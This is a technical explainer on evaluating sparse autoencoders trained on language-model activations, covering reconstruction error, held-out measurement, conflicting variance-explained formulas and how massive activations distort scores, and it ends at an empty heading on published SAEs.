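# Evaluating sparse autoencoders: reconstruction metrics, held-out measurement and memorisation

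## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what is there to measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to make that activity easier to interpret. It takes a vector from inside the model, rewrites it as a short list of weighted directions, and adds those directions up to approximate the original vector. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs, and it builds on decades of work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing. Researchers usually start evaluating a new SAE by measuring how closely the sum matches the original vector and how many directions it uses.

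### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Vision models compute the same kind of vector for patches of an image. The model's architecture fixes the vector's length, d, and in some layers each entry is the output of a single neuron.

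Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An observer who sees only that this neuron is active can't tell which of the four the model is processing.

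*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers one explanation. A feature here is a reusable piece of information, such as "this text is in Korean". A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. At most d directions can all be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, so features interfere when there are more of them than dimensions. The interference stays tolerable when features are rare because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, only a few are active on any one input, so most of the possible interference never occurs. On this account, an activation is roughly a fixed baseline plus a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

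The account may be wrong, or only partly right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and some of what models represent does not fit single directions well. Researchers who train an SAE are betting that sparse sums of directions describe a model's representations closely enough to be useful.

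### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has to supply both the directions and the coefficients. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, use this baseline form, here with simplified symbols:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a baseline b from the activation x, takes the dot product of the result with each row of the matrix W, and adds the corresponding offset from c. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. This gives the code z, which has one coefficient for each of n latents. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is the direction for one latent. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's coefficient, sums the results and adds b back to give the reconstruction x̂.

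The number of latents, n, is called the dictionary width and is normally much larger than d. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which are 8 and 32 times the length of its activations. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

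Older dictionary-learning methods search for the best coefficients for each activation separately. An SAE's encoder predicts them in a single pass, which takes little enough compute to run on billions of activations but does not guarantee the best coefficients. Bricken and colleagues preferred this weaker method both for its efficiency and because they worried that a stronger one might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

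Training adjusts W, D, b and c to lower the average of a loss over a very large number of activations (8 billion in that study). The classic loss is

loss(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared entry-by-entry differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

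Without the sparsity penalty, an SAE with 2d latents can copy any activation x exactly by using one latent for the positive part of each entry and another for the negative part. This explains nothing about the activation. Shu and colleagues describe an SAE without the sparsity term as free to memorise its training data. Copying is a different failure from memorisation, though, because it works just as well on activations outside the training data.

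### How SAEs enforce sparsity

Researchers try to keep L0 small. L0 is the number of non-zero coefficients per activation, and it is reported as an average. Ordinary gradient-based training cannot lower L0 directly, because a tiny change in a coefficient almost never changes the count. SAE designs differ mainly in how they work around this problem.

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty use the sum of the coefficients as a proxy for the number that are nonzero. The penalty also pulls every active coefficient towards zero, an effect called shrinkage. The penalty works only if the decoder directions have a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower it by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions, with no gain in sparsity.

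TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keep the k largest coefficients for each activation and set the rest to zero. The researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k, so training needs no L1 penalty.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes that rule. The method keeps the m × k largest coefficients across a batch of m activations, so the number of latents used per activation varies but averages k. In one of the paper's SAEs, some activations used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that an activation's code does not depend on the rest of the batch.

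*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) presents JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The loss penalises L0 directly, and training adjusts the thresholds using an approximate gradient.

### A worked example

As an example, we use an SAE with three latents to reconstruct the two-dimensional activation x = (3, 4.5). The latents' decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. To keep the arithmetic short, we give the encoder the same three directions, set all the offsets to zero, and apply TopK with k = 1.

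The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives 3, 4.5 and 3 × 0.6 + 4.5 × 0.8 = 5.4. TopK keeps only the largest, so the code is (0, 0, 5.4). The decoder computes 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). Subtracting this from x gives (−0.24, 0.18), so the squared error is 0.0576 + 0.0324 = 0.09.

Other codes for the same activation give other results:

| Code | Reconstruction | L0 | Squared error |
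|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 5.4): third latent only | (3.24, 4.32) | 1 | 0.09 |
| (0, 0, 4.9): third latent, with an L1 penalty of λ = 1 | (2.94, 3.92) | 1 | 0.34 |
| (3, 4.5, 0): first and second latents | (3, 4.5) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 4.5): no third latent in the dictionary | (0, 4.5) | 1 | 9 |

The second row shows shrinkage. Lowering the coefficient from 5.4 to 4.9 adds 0.25 to the squared error and takes 0.5 off the penalty, so the loss falls even though the reconstruction is worse. In the third row the reconstruction is perfect, but it uses a second active latent. This encoder would not produce that code. With k = 2 it would keep the latents with values 4.5 and 5.4, whose directions overlap, and the reconstruction would overshoot to (3.24, 8.82). Training is meant to adjust the weights to reduce such errors.

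### Judging an SAE without the right answer

The code with two latents has the lower squared error, but the code with one latent could still be correct. Suppose the model produced this activation by writing a single feature along (0.6, 0.8), plus a little noise. Then the code with one latent is the true description, and its error of 0.09 is the noise. We can't tell from the activation alone which code is correct. Barez and colleagues discuss this as the problem of identifiability, the question of whether training recovers the true directions, if there are any, or one of several decompositions that reconstruct about equally well.

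Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check latents against. Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for an equivalent of the test loss that guides most machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. Instead, they read examples by hand, counted how often latents fired, measured reconstruction error, and experimented on toy models whose features they knew. Researchers still build artificial cases so that they know the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests the field's usual quality scores on a synthetic model with a known dictionary of about 16,000 features.

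Reconstruction error is convenient because anyone can compute it on any activation, without labels. Whether a low error accompanies good features is a separate empirical question. Even as a measure of fidelity, the error means little without L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that for a given training method and dictionary size, it is typically impossible to make the code sparser without losing accuracy, so a researcher can nearly always lower the error by allowing more active latents. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d, so a low error reported without L0 could come from an autoencoder that only copies its input.

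For this reason Gao and colleagues report L0 together with a normalised squared error, which is the SAE's error divided by the error from always predicting the mean activation. In *SAEBench*, a suite of SAE evaluations, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend training several SAEs of each kind, with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. One method then beats another if its error is lower across the range. Matching a single sparsity level is difficult with designs that do not set L0 directly. Bussmann and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of JumpReLU SAEs for comparing SAEs of significantly different sparsity.

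Reconstruction error also depends on the SAE's width. In the worked example, removing the third latent raised the error from 0.09 to 9 while L0 stayed at 1. Adding a fourth latent that points exactly along (3, 4.5) would bring the error to zero, again with one active latent. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many latents, spread densely through the whole space, could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent at a time, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Its code would identify each activation but reveal nothing about the activation's parts. They conclude that comparing errors across different widths is unfair, because a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck. Karvonen and colleagues repeat the example and call the sparsity-fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

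### Sample error and expected error

That limiting dictionary would work on every activation, but a finite version would not. Suppose we store N activations and build an SAE with N latents, one pointing along each stored activation. With k = 1, its error on the stored activations is zero. It reconstructs a new activation using whichever stored direction fits best, and the error may be large.

"The error" of an SAE can mean two things. The sample error is the average squared error over a particular collection of activations. The expected error is the average over the whole distribution that the collection came from, meaning every activation the model would produce on text of that kind, weighted by how often it would occur. Barez and colleagues write the SAE training objective as an expectation over the whole distribution. No one can compute that expectation, so in practice training minimises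 the sample error.

Machine-learning textbooks call the two quantities empirical risk and expected (or population) risk. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) treats the sample average as a Monte Carlo estimate of the expected value, meaning an estimate from random draws. It also describes a deliberately absurd model that stores the right answer for each training example and returns a default value, such as zero, for everything else. This model has the lowest possible sample error but no practical value.

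*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) states that, for a fixed model, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the expected error, meaning that it would be right on average over many random draws of the sample. An SAE is not fixed with respect to its own training activations, because training chose the weights to make the error on those activations small. The training error therefore tends to be below the expected error. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the difference in performance between seen and unseen examples the generalisation gap. For an SAE, this gap is the error on held-out activations minus the error on the training activations. Held-out activations come from text or images that were not used in training but are drawn from the same distribution.

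To estimate the gap, researchers split their data into three parts before training. They fit the SAE's weights on the training data and use the validation data to choose λ or k, the width, and when to stop training. Choosing the version with the best validation score favours one that happened to suit those activations, so its score is slightly better than it would be on new ones. Researchers therefore use the third part, the test data, only for the final score.

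## How is variance explained calculated, and why do the formulas disagree?

At least four formulas are called "variance explained", so two researchers can get different numbers for the same SAE on the same held-out activations. The differences can be large enough to change which of two SAEs looks better. All four formulas start from the squared error.

### Mean squared error and cosine similarity

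The mean squared error (MSE) of an SAE is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over a set of activations. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) uses this definition, which sums the squared differences over all d entries of an activation. Other code also divides by d. Activations in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, so dividing by d makes the MSE 2,304 times smaller.

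MSE depends on the scale of the activations. If we multiply every activation and every reconstruction by 10, the MSE rises by a factor of 100, although the SAE is no worse. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* shows that the mean and spread of activation lengths differ from layer to layer in GPT-2 small, with similar effects in LLaMA-2 and Gemma. An MSE from one layer is therefore hard to compare with an MSE from another. Some guides still set fixed thresholds. For example, coairesearch's *sae evaluation* rates an MSE below 0.01 as excellent and one above 0.10 as poor. Dividing all the activations and reconstructions by 10 would reduce an MSE of 0.5 to 0.005, which would change the SAE's rating from poor to excellent.

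Cosine similarity measures the angle between an activation and its reconstruction:

cos(x, x̂) = (x · x̂) / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the activation and its reconstruction point the same way, and researchers usually report the mean over activations. The formula divides by the lengths of both vectors, so cosine similarity does not measure shrinkage. In the previous section's worked example, the reconstructions (3.24, 4.32) and (2.94, 3.92) both have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the activation (3, 4.5), although the second has almost four times the squared error.

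Cosine similarity can also be high just because a reconstruction captures what all the activations have in common. Suppose a model produces only the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1). Always predicting their mean, (10, 0), gives a cosine similarity of 0.995 with each, above the 0.95 that coairesearch calls excellent, even though the prediction is the same for both.

### Variance explained

Variance explained corrects for both the scale and the mean. With μ as the mean activation and each sum running over all the activations,

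FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

variance explained = 1 − FVU

FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the normalised error that Gao and colleagues report. Multiplying all the activations and reconstructions by 10 multiplies both sums by 100 and leaves the ratio unchanged. The person who always predicts (10, 0) now scores 0. Despite the word "fraction", FVU has no upper limit. An SAE that does worse than always predicting the mean has an FVU above 1 and a negative variance explained.

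We can call this the pooled formula because it totals all the errors and all the distances separately before dividing. It extends R², the standard measure of fit in regression, from single numbers to vectors. An error of a given size counts the same whether the activation is typical or extreme, and whatever the error's direction. Activations far from the mean and directions with a large spread make up most of the denominator, and in some models a single direction makes up most of it.

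### Dividing before averaging

The per-activation formula divides each activation's squared error by that activation's own squared distance from the mean, and then averages the N ratios:

per-activation FVU = (1/N) Σ (‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − μ‖²)

Suppose an SAE reconstructs four one-dimensional activations, −10, −1, 1 and 10, as −9, 0, 0 and 9. The mean activation is 0 and every squared error is 1. The pooled formula divides the total squared error, 4, by the total squared distance from the mean, 100 + 1 + 1 + 100 = 202, which leaves 2.0% of the variance unexplained and 98.0% explained. The per-activation formula averages the ratios 1/100, 1/1, 1/1 and 1/100 to get 0.505, so the variance explained is 49.5%.

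Both numbers are calculated correctly, but the formulas weight the activations differently. The SAE captures the two large activations almost entirely and reduces the two small ones to zero. The small activations barely affect the pooled score because together they contribute only 2 of the 202 units of squared distance, but they get half the weight in the per-activation average. An activation very close to the mean can dominate the per-activation score because its ratio has a tiny denominator, and one exactly at the mean makes the ratio undefined.

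The per-dimension formula also divides before averaging, but it computes an FVU for each of the d entries of the vector instead of for each activation. It then subtracts the average FVU from 1. Applying an ordinary one-variable R² function to each column of the data and taking the mean gives the same result. Suppose activations have two entries, one with a variance of 100 and one with a variance of 1, and the SAE's errors have a variance of 1 in each. The pooled formula gives 1 − 2/101, or 98.0%. The per-dimension formula gives 1 − (1/100 + 1/1)/2, or 49.5%.

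The per-dimension score also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the same data by 45 degrees, each entry has an activation variance of 50.5 and an error variance of 1, and the per-dimension score becomes 98.0%, the same as the pooled score. The pooled score doesn't change, because rotation preserves distances. This dependence on axes is a serious drawback for SAEs in particular, since researchers use them on the assumption that the model's features don't line up with individual entries.

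### Using the variance of the residual

The residual-variance formula replaces the squared error with the variance of the error:

variance explained = 1 − Σⱼ Var(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) / Σⱼ Var(xⱼ)

Here j runs over the entries of the vector, and each variance is over the activations. The formula resembles the per-dimension one, but it adds up the variances before dividing, so rotation does not affect it. Its weakness is that a constant offset in the reconstructions does not change the score, because the variance of the error measures only spread around the average error.

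Suppose an SAE reconstructs −10, −1, 1 and 10 as 0, 9, 11 and 20, so that every reconstruction is 10 too high. Because the error is constant, its variance is zero and the residual-variance formula gives 100%. The pooled formula divides the total squared error (400) by the inputs' total squared deviation from their mean (202) and subtracts the result from 1, which gives −98.0%.

An exact identity connects the two formulas:

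average of ‖x − x̂‖² = Σⱼ Var(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) + ‖average of (x − x̂)‖²

In the example, the left side is 100, the variance is 0 and the squared average error is 10² = 100. Because the squared average error is never negative, the residual-variance score can never be lower than the pooled score on the same data. The two scores are equal when the average error is zero.

Training pushes the average error towards zero, because adding a nonzero average error to the decoder bias b, while adjusting the encoder's offsets to keep the codes the same, would lower the squared error. The two formulas should therefore nearly agree for a well-trained SAE scored on text like its training text. They can differ when the activations on the evaluation text have a different mean, or when the SAE has no decoder bias. *SynthSAEBench*, a 2026 benchmark built on artificial activations, includes "matching pursuit" SAEs,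 which select latents one after another and have no decoder bias.

The table compares three formulas on the same four activations. The middle column is for an SAE that reconstructs the small activations exactly but halves the large ones.

| Formula | Reconstructed as −9, 0, 0, 9 | Reconstructed as −5, −1, 1, 5 | Reconstructed as 0, 9, 11, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 98.0% | 75.2% | −98.0% |
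| Per-activation | 49.5% | 87.5% | −4,950% |
| Residual-variance | 98.0% | 75.2% | 100% |

With only one entry per activation, the per-dimension formula gives the same results as the pooled one. The first two columns matter most for comparing SAEs because the pooled formula ranks the first SAE well above the second, and the per-activation formula reverses the order.

### A comparison that needed correcting

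Stefan Heimersheim (StefanHex), an interpretability researcher, ran into this problem while comparing SAEs with clustering. Clustering replaces each activation with the centre of the group it belongs to, so it is roughly an SAE with an L0 of 1. Heimersheim scored the clustering with his own code, using the pooled formula, and took the SAE scores from Neuronpedia, a website that displays SAEBench results. Both evaluations used 128-token passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so the scores seemed comparable. Clustering appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with an L0 above 100 could match.

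Heimersheim corrected the data and marked the original claim as no longer true. Most of the difference came from a mismatch between formulas, as SAEBench, like the SAE training library SAELens, was using the per-activation formula. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean when computing the variance, but fixing that barely changed the results.

The cause was easy to miss in the code. One reader of Heimersheim's explanation thought that SAELens summed the errors and the distances separately, as the pooled formula requires. Heimersheim replied that the sum ran over the entries of each vector, not over the activations. The code then divided the two sums for each activation and averaged the ratios in a later line. Another commenter argued that this was a bug rather than an alternative definition, because the result is not a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be close to zero.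 Heimersheim also thought the pooled formula was more sensible, and could not think of a natural quantity that the per-activation version measures.

However, when he scored several SAEs with both formulas, the two FVUs were roughly proportional within a layer, though their ratio differed between layers 3 and 4. He concluded that the choice of formula matters little when comparing SAEs, as long as everyone uses the same one.

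A short calculation shows when to expect this. Write D for an activation's squared distance from the mean, and suppose that the size of an SAE's error has nothing to do with D. Then

per-activation FVU = pooled FVU × (average of D) × (average of 1/D)

The two averages depend only on the activations, so the multiplier is the same for every SAE on a layer but differs between layers. It is never below 1. For the activations −10, −1, 1 and 10, it is 50.5 × 0.505, or about 25.5, which raises the unexplained variance from 2.0% to 50.5%. In Heimersheim's comparison, a multiplier above 1 would have lowered the scores of the SAEs but not those of the clustering.

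The supposition doesn't always hold. The SAE that halves the large activations makes all its errors far from the mean, and its per-activation FVU is lower than its pooled FVU. Designs that treat small activations differently, for example by using fewer latents on them, could swap ranks in the same way. Heimersheim's observation is good evidence about the SAEs he plotted, but it doesn't guarantee that the rankings will agree for new designs.

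### What the libraries and recent papers use

The formula in SAEBench affects many results because the suite is, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. After finding the discrepancy, Heimersheim wrote that he was in touch with SAEBench's authors about changing the formula or offering both versions, and that he would probably do the same for SAELens. Scores from before and after such a change can carry the same label. SAEBench's project page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, also offers both the main version and a frozen branch that reproduces all the results of the original paper, so "computed with SAEBench" does not identify which code was run.

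Two papers with close ties to these libraries state the pooled formula. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which presents itself as an extension of SAELens, divides the average squared error by the total variance, written as the average squared length of the activations minus the squared length of their mean. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), which follows SAEBench in its choice of models and layers, divides the average squared error by the average squared distance from the mean activation. The two denominators are algebraically identical. A blog post, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), uses the same quantity under the name R².

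A formula in a paper is weaker evidence of how the numbers were calculated than the code that produced them. The four activations used above can test any installed version of a library. With the reconstructions −9, 0, 0 and 9, a result of 98.0% means the library pooled the errors, and 49.5% means it averaged the ratios. A second test, with every reconstruction 10 too high, distinguishes the pooled formula, which gives −98.0%, from the residual-variance formula, which gives 100%.

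Other papers from the same year use the residual-variance formula. Chaudhry and colleagues call it "explained variance". Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, call it the fraction of variance explained and take each variance over all the scored tokens. The formula is also standard outside interpretability. The documentation for PerMetrics, a general library of performance metrics, lists it on the *EVS* page as the "explained variance score" for regression. A researcher who picks a regression function by its name may therefore get a score that constant offsets do not affect.

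Scores from Luo and colleagues and from Brzozowski and Chung are easy to compare by mistake, because both groups train SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. But Luo and colleagues use a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data and apply the residual-variance formula to text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. Brzozowski and Chung apply the pooled formula to OpenWebText. If the average error is small, the formulas may account for very little of any difference between the two sets of scores, but a reader can't check this without the average error.

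Variance explained is not directly comparable across models, even with the same formula and kind of SAE. Luo and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on Pythia and Gemma, each with 16,384 latents and a budget of 20 active latents per token. The SAEs explained 93.1% of the variance on Pythia and 72.9% on Gemma. Under coairesearch's fixed thresholds, the first score is excellent and the second only fair.

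### Whose mean is the baseline?

Variance explained measures improvement over a constant prediction, so the choice of constant matters. The usual one is the mean of the activations in the evaluation sample. A researcher could also use the mean of the training activations, or use zero by not subtracting a mean at all. For any constant m and a sample of N activations with mean μ,

Σ‖x − m‖² = Σ‖x − μ‖² + N‖μ − m‖²

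The sample's own mean therefore gives the smallest denominator and the lowest score. With a large sample from the training distribution, the training mean lies close to μ and gives almost the same score, but a baseline of zero may give a different one. If we add 100 to each of the four activations and to the reconstructions −9, 0, 0 and 9, the SAE still explains 98.0% with the mean as the baseline. With zero as the baseline, it explains 99.99%, and a constant reconstruction of 100 explains 99.5%. Heimersheim's omission of the mean made little difference on his data, but the effect depends on how far a layer's activations lie from zero.

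Some scores use a different baseline. Luo and colleagues tested whether the latents active on earlier tokens help to reconstruct the current one, and they report an R² whose denominator is the squared error of a standard SAE. On Pythia, adding the latents from one token earlier removed 0.89% of the error left by a BatchTopK SAE. That SAE left about 7% of the variance unexplained, so the gain is roughly 0.06 percentage points of ordinary variance explained. The two measures are easy to confuse because both are one minus a ratio of squared errors.

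### Averaging over batches

Evaluation code processes activations in batches because millions of them do not fit in memory. If it computes variance explained for each batch and then averages the results, it again divides too early, and the result depends on which activations share a batch. With the same reconstructions as before (−9, 0, 0 and 9), suppose −10 and 10 are in one batch and −1 and 1 are in another. The batches leave 1% and 100% of the variance unexplained, so the average variance explained is 49.5%. If −10 and −1 are in one batch and 1 and 10 are in the other, each batch has a total squared distance from its own mean of 40.5 and a total squared error of 2, so the average is 95.1%. The pooled score is 98.0% however the data is split into batches.

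Using each batch's own mean also makes the denominator too small, because a batch's activations lie closer on average to their own mean than to the overall mean. For m independent activations, the expected shortfall is one part in m, or about 0.05% for a batch of 2,048. The shortfall can be larger if a batch contains only a few documents, because tokens from the same document are not independent and the batch mean includes part of what distinguishes those documents from other text.

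Large batches of well-shuffled activations make all these differences small. Exact pooling is also simple, because the code needs only four running totals: the number of activations, the sum of the activations, the sum of their squared lengths and the sum of the squared errors. After the last batch, it applies the variance expression that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use and divides once. When the mean is large compared with the spread, that expression subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so the totals need high numerical precision.

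Averaging across layers raises a similar problem. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but reconstructs the activations of several layers from a single code. Joining those layers into one long vector and pooling the errors would make the score depend mostly on the layer with the largest activations. The advice in the online discussion of Heimersheim's correction was to calculate a score for each layer separately, and to average the scores only if they are similar.

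### Scoring before or after normalisation

Researchers often rescale activations before giving them to an SAE, so that the same training settings work on different layers. The effect on variance explained depends on the kind of rescaling. Dividing every activation by the same number changes the MSE but not the variance explained, because the squared error and the total variance change by the same factor. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, a rival method called Temporal Feature Analysis scales its inputs this way, so that their average length is 1.

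Another option is to rescale each activation separately, as Chaudhry and colleagues do, to a length of √d, so that its entries have an average square of 1. This removes differences in length between activations, and therefore part of the variance that an SAE would otherwise have to explain. It also changes how much each activation counts, because it magnifies errors on short activations and shrinks errors on long ones.

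Rescaling the four activations to length 1 turns them into −1, −1, 1 and 1, and turns the reconstructions −9, 0, 0 and 9 into −0.9, 0, 0 and 0.9. The total squared error is then 2.02 and the total squared distance is 4, so the pooled formula gives 49.5%, the same as the per-activation score on the original data. In general, if the rescaled activations have a mean of zero, the pooled formula after rescaling equals an average of per-activation ratios, with each activation's squared length as the denominator. Two papers can therefore both state the pooled formula but weight activations very differently, if only one of them rescales the activations first.

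A researcher can undo the rescaling before scoring by multiplying each reconstruction by the original length of its activation and dividing by the standard length. This gives a score in the model's own units, the same units in which the model would receive the reconstruction. However, the length comes from the original activation and the SAE did not have to predict it, so a researcher who does this needs to report it.

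### What a paper must state

To make its score comparable with others, a paper needs to give the full formula, including whether the numerator is the squared error or the variance of the error, and whether the division comes before or after averaging over activations, entries and batches. It also needs to name the baseline, the units, the model and layer, the evaluation text, the number of tokens, and any positions left out. Luo and colleagues, for instance, drop the marker at the start of each sequence from their training activations, so a score that includes that position would cover a different set of activations. The paper should also report L0 and dictionary width beside the score, for the reasons given in the previous section, and give the library version so that readers can check the code.

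A paper can report all of this in a few lines, as in this example for an imaginary SAE: "Variance explained is 0.91, calculated as one minus total squared error divided by total squared distance from the evaluation mean, with both totals summed over all batches before dividing. We scored 2 million held-out tokens from the Pile at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, in the model's original units, excluding the first position of each sequence. The SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 20." If the paper also includes the MSE, the total variance and the average error vector, readers can convert between the pooled and residual-variance formulas. They can't calculate the per-activation score from these values, so comparing the result with older SAEBench results requires running the SAE again.

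## What does variance explained miss, and do loss-based measures catch it?

Even with an agreed formula, a single direction can supply nearly all of the variance explained score, because the score weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. The score also doesn't measure how the SAE's errors affect the model's later layers.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens have activation vectors far larger than the rest, because a few entries in those vectors are very large. Researchers call these massive activations. They arise in early layers, often on the first token of a passage, and later tokens direct much of their attention to the tokens that have them. These tokens seem to act as "attention sinks", which absorb attention that has no useful target.

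Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few tokens with very large values can account for most of it. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some direction and the other 99 have a value of 0. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If the variance in all the other directions adds up to 100, this direction holds 99% of the total, although it only separates 1% of the tokens from the rest.

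The first principal component (PC1) of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that PC1 accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the language models it studied. Training creates this imbalance. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. In copies with random weights, it accounts for about 5% or less at every layer.

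### Splitting the score in two

Any vector splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. We can therefore split an SAE's total squared error into E₁, the error along PC1, and E₂, the error in all other directions. The total squared distance of the activations from their mean splits in the same way, into T₁ and T₂. Writing w for PC1's share of the variance, T₁ / (T₁ + T₂), we get

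total FVU = (E₁ + E₂) / (T₁ + T₂) = w × (E₁ / T₁) + (1 − w) × (E₂ / T₂)

E₁ / T₁ is the FVU along PC1, and E₂ / T₂ is what Delisle and Tan call the content FVU. Total FVU is the average of the two, weighted by variance.

The SAEs in their experiments reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, with E₁ making up less than 0.3% of the total error. If we ignore it,

content FVU ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

In the invented example above, w is 0.99, so an SAE that reconstructs PC1 perfectly and explains 99.5% of the total variance leaves 0.5% / 1% = 50% of the content variance unexplained.

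### Scores for nine models

For each model, Delisle and Tan trained several TopK SAEs on middle-layer activations from 5 million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activation has entries, with 64 latents active at a time. The table gives average scores on 200,000 tokens from the collection's test set.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Content FVU |
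|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 98.97% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAEs have the highest variance explained and the worst content FVU, which is about 890 times their total FVU. The ratio is much smaller for the two Gemma models, at 4.5 and 3.3. Gemma-2-9B ranks last on variance explained but fifth of nine on content FVU.

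The Qwen SAEs are still of some use despite a content FVU of 33%. Delisle and Tan compared one of them with a simpler method that also uses 64 numbers per token. For each activation, this method chooses the 64 principal components, excluding PC1, that fit it best. On a sample of the training activations, it left 47% of the content variance unexplained, while the SAE left 32%.

PC1's share depends on the model, the layer and the text, so it matters most for comparisons across them. It may be part of the reason Luo and colleagues explained much more of the variance on Pythia than on Gemma. Two SAEs scored on the same activations have the same w. If both reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, total and content FVU rank them in the same order, but their total FVUs can be nearly equal. For Qwen, a change to the training method cut content FVU by a third but raised variance explained only from 99.963%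 to 99.976%.

That ranking can also fail. Whitening rescales activations before training so that they vary by similar amounts in most directions, which removes PC1's special weight. On Qwen, whitening lowered content FVU by 39% but multiplied total FVU by 2.4, because the SAE made larger errors along PC1.

### The same SAE on longer passages

Massive activations are most common near the start of a passage. If a researcher cuts the evaluation text into longer passages, fewer of the tokens are near a start, and PC1's share of the variance falls. Delisle and Tan scored one published SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of three lengths, with 100,000 tokens each time:

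| Passage length in tokens | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 97.6% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 93.7% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 88.1% | 17.8% |

Variance explained drops by more than nine percentage points, although the SAE reconstructs everything outside PC1 slightly better. A reader who saw only the variance explained would conclude that the SAE does worse on long passages.

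Leaving out the first token of each passage is a common precaution, but it works only for some models. It reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B the share falls only from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it stays above 99%. Even in Llama, the precaution works only if the tokeniser adds its usual marker at the start of the text. Without that marker, PC1 still holds 91% of the variance after the first token is removed.

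### Published SAEs

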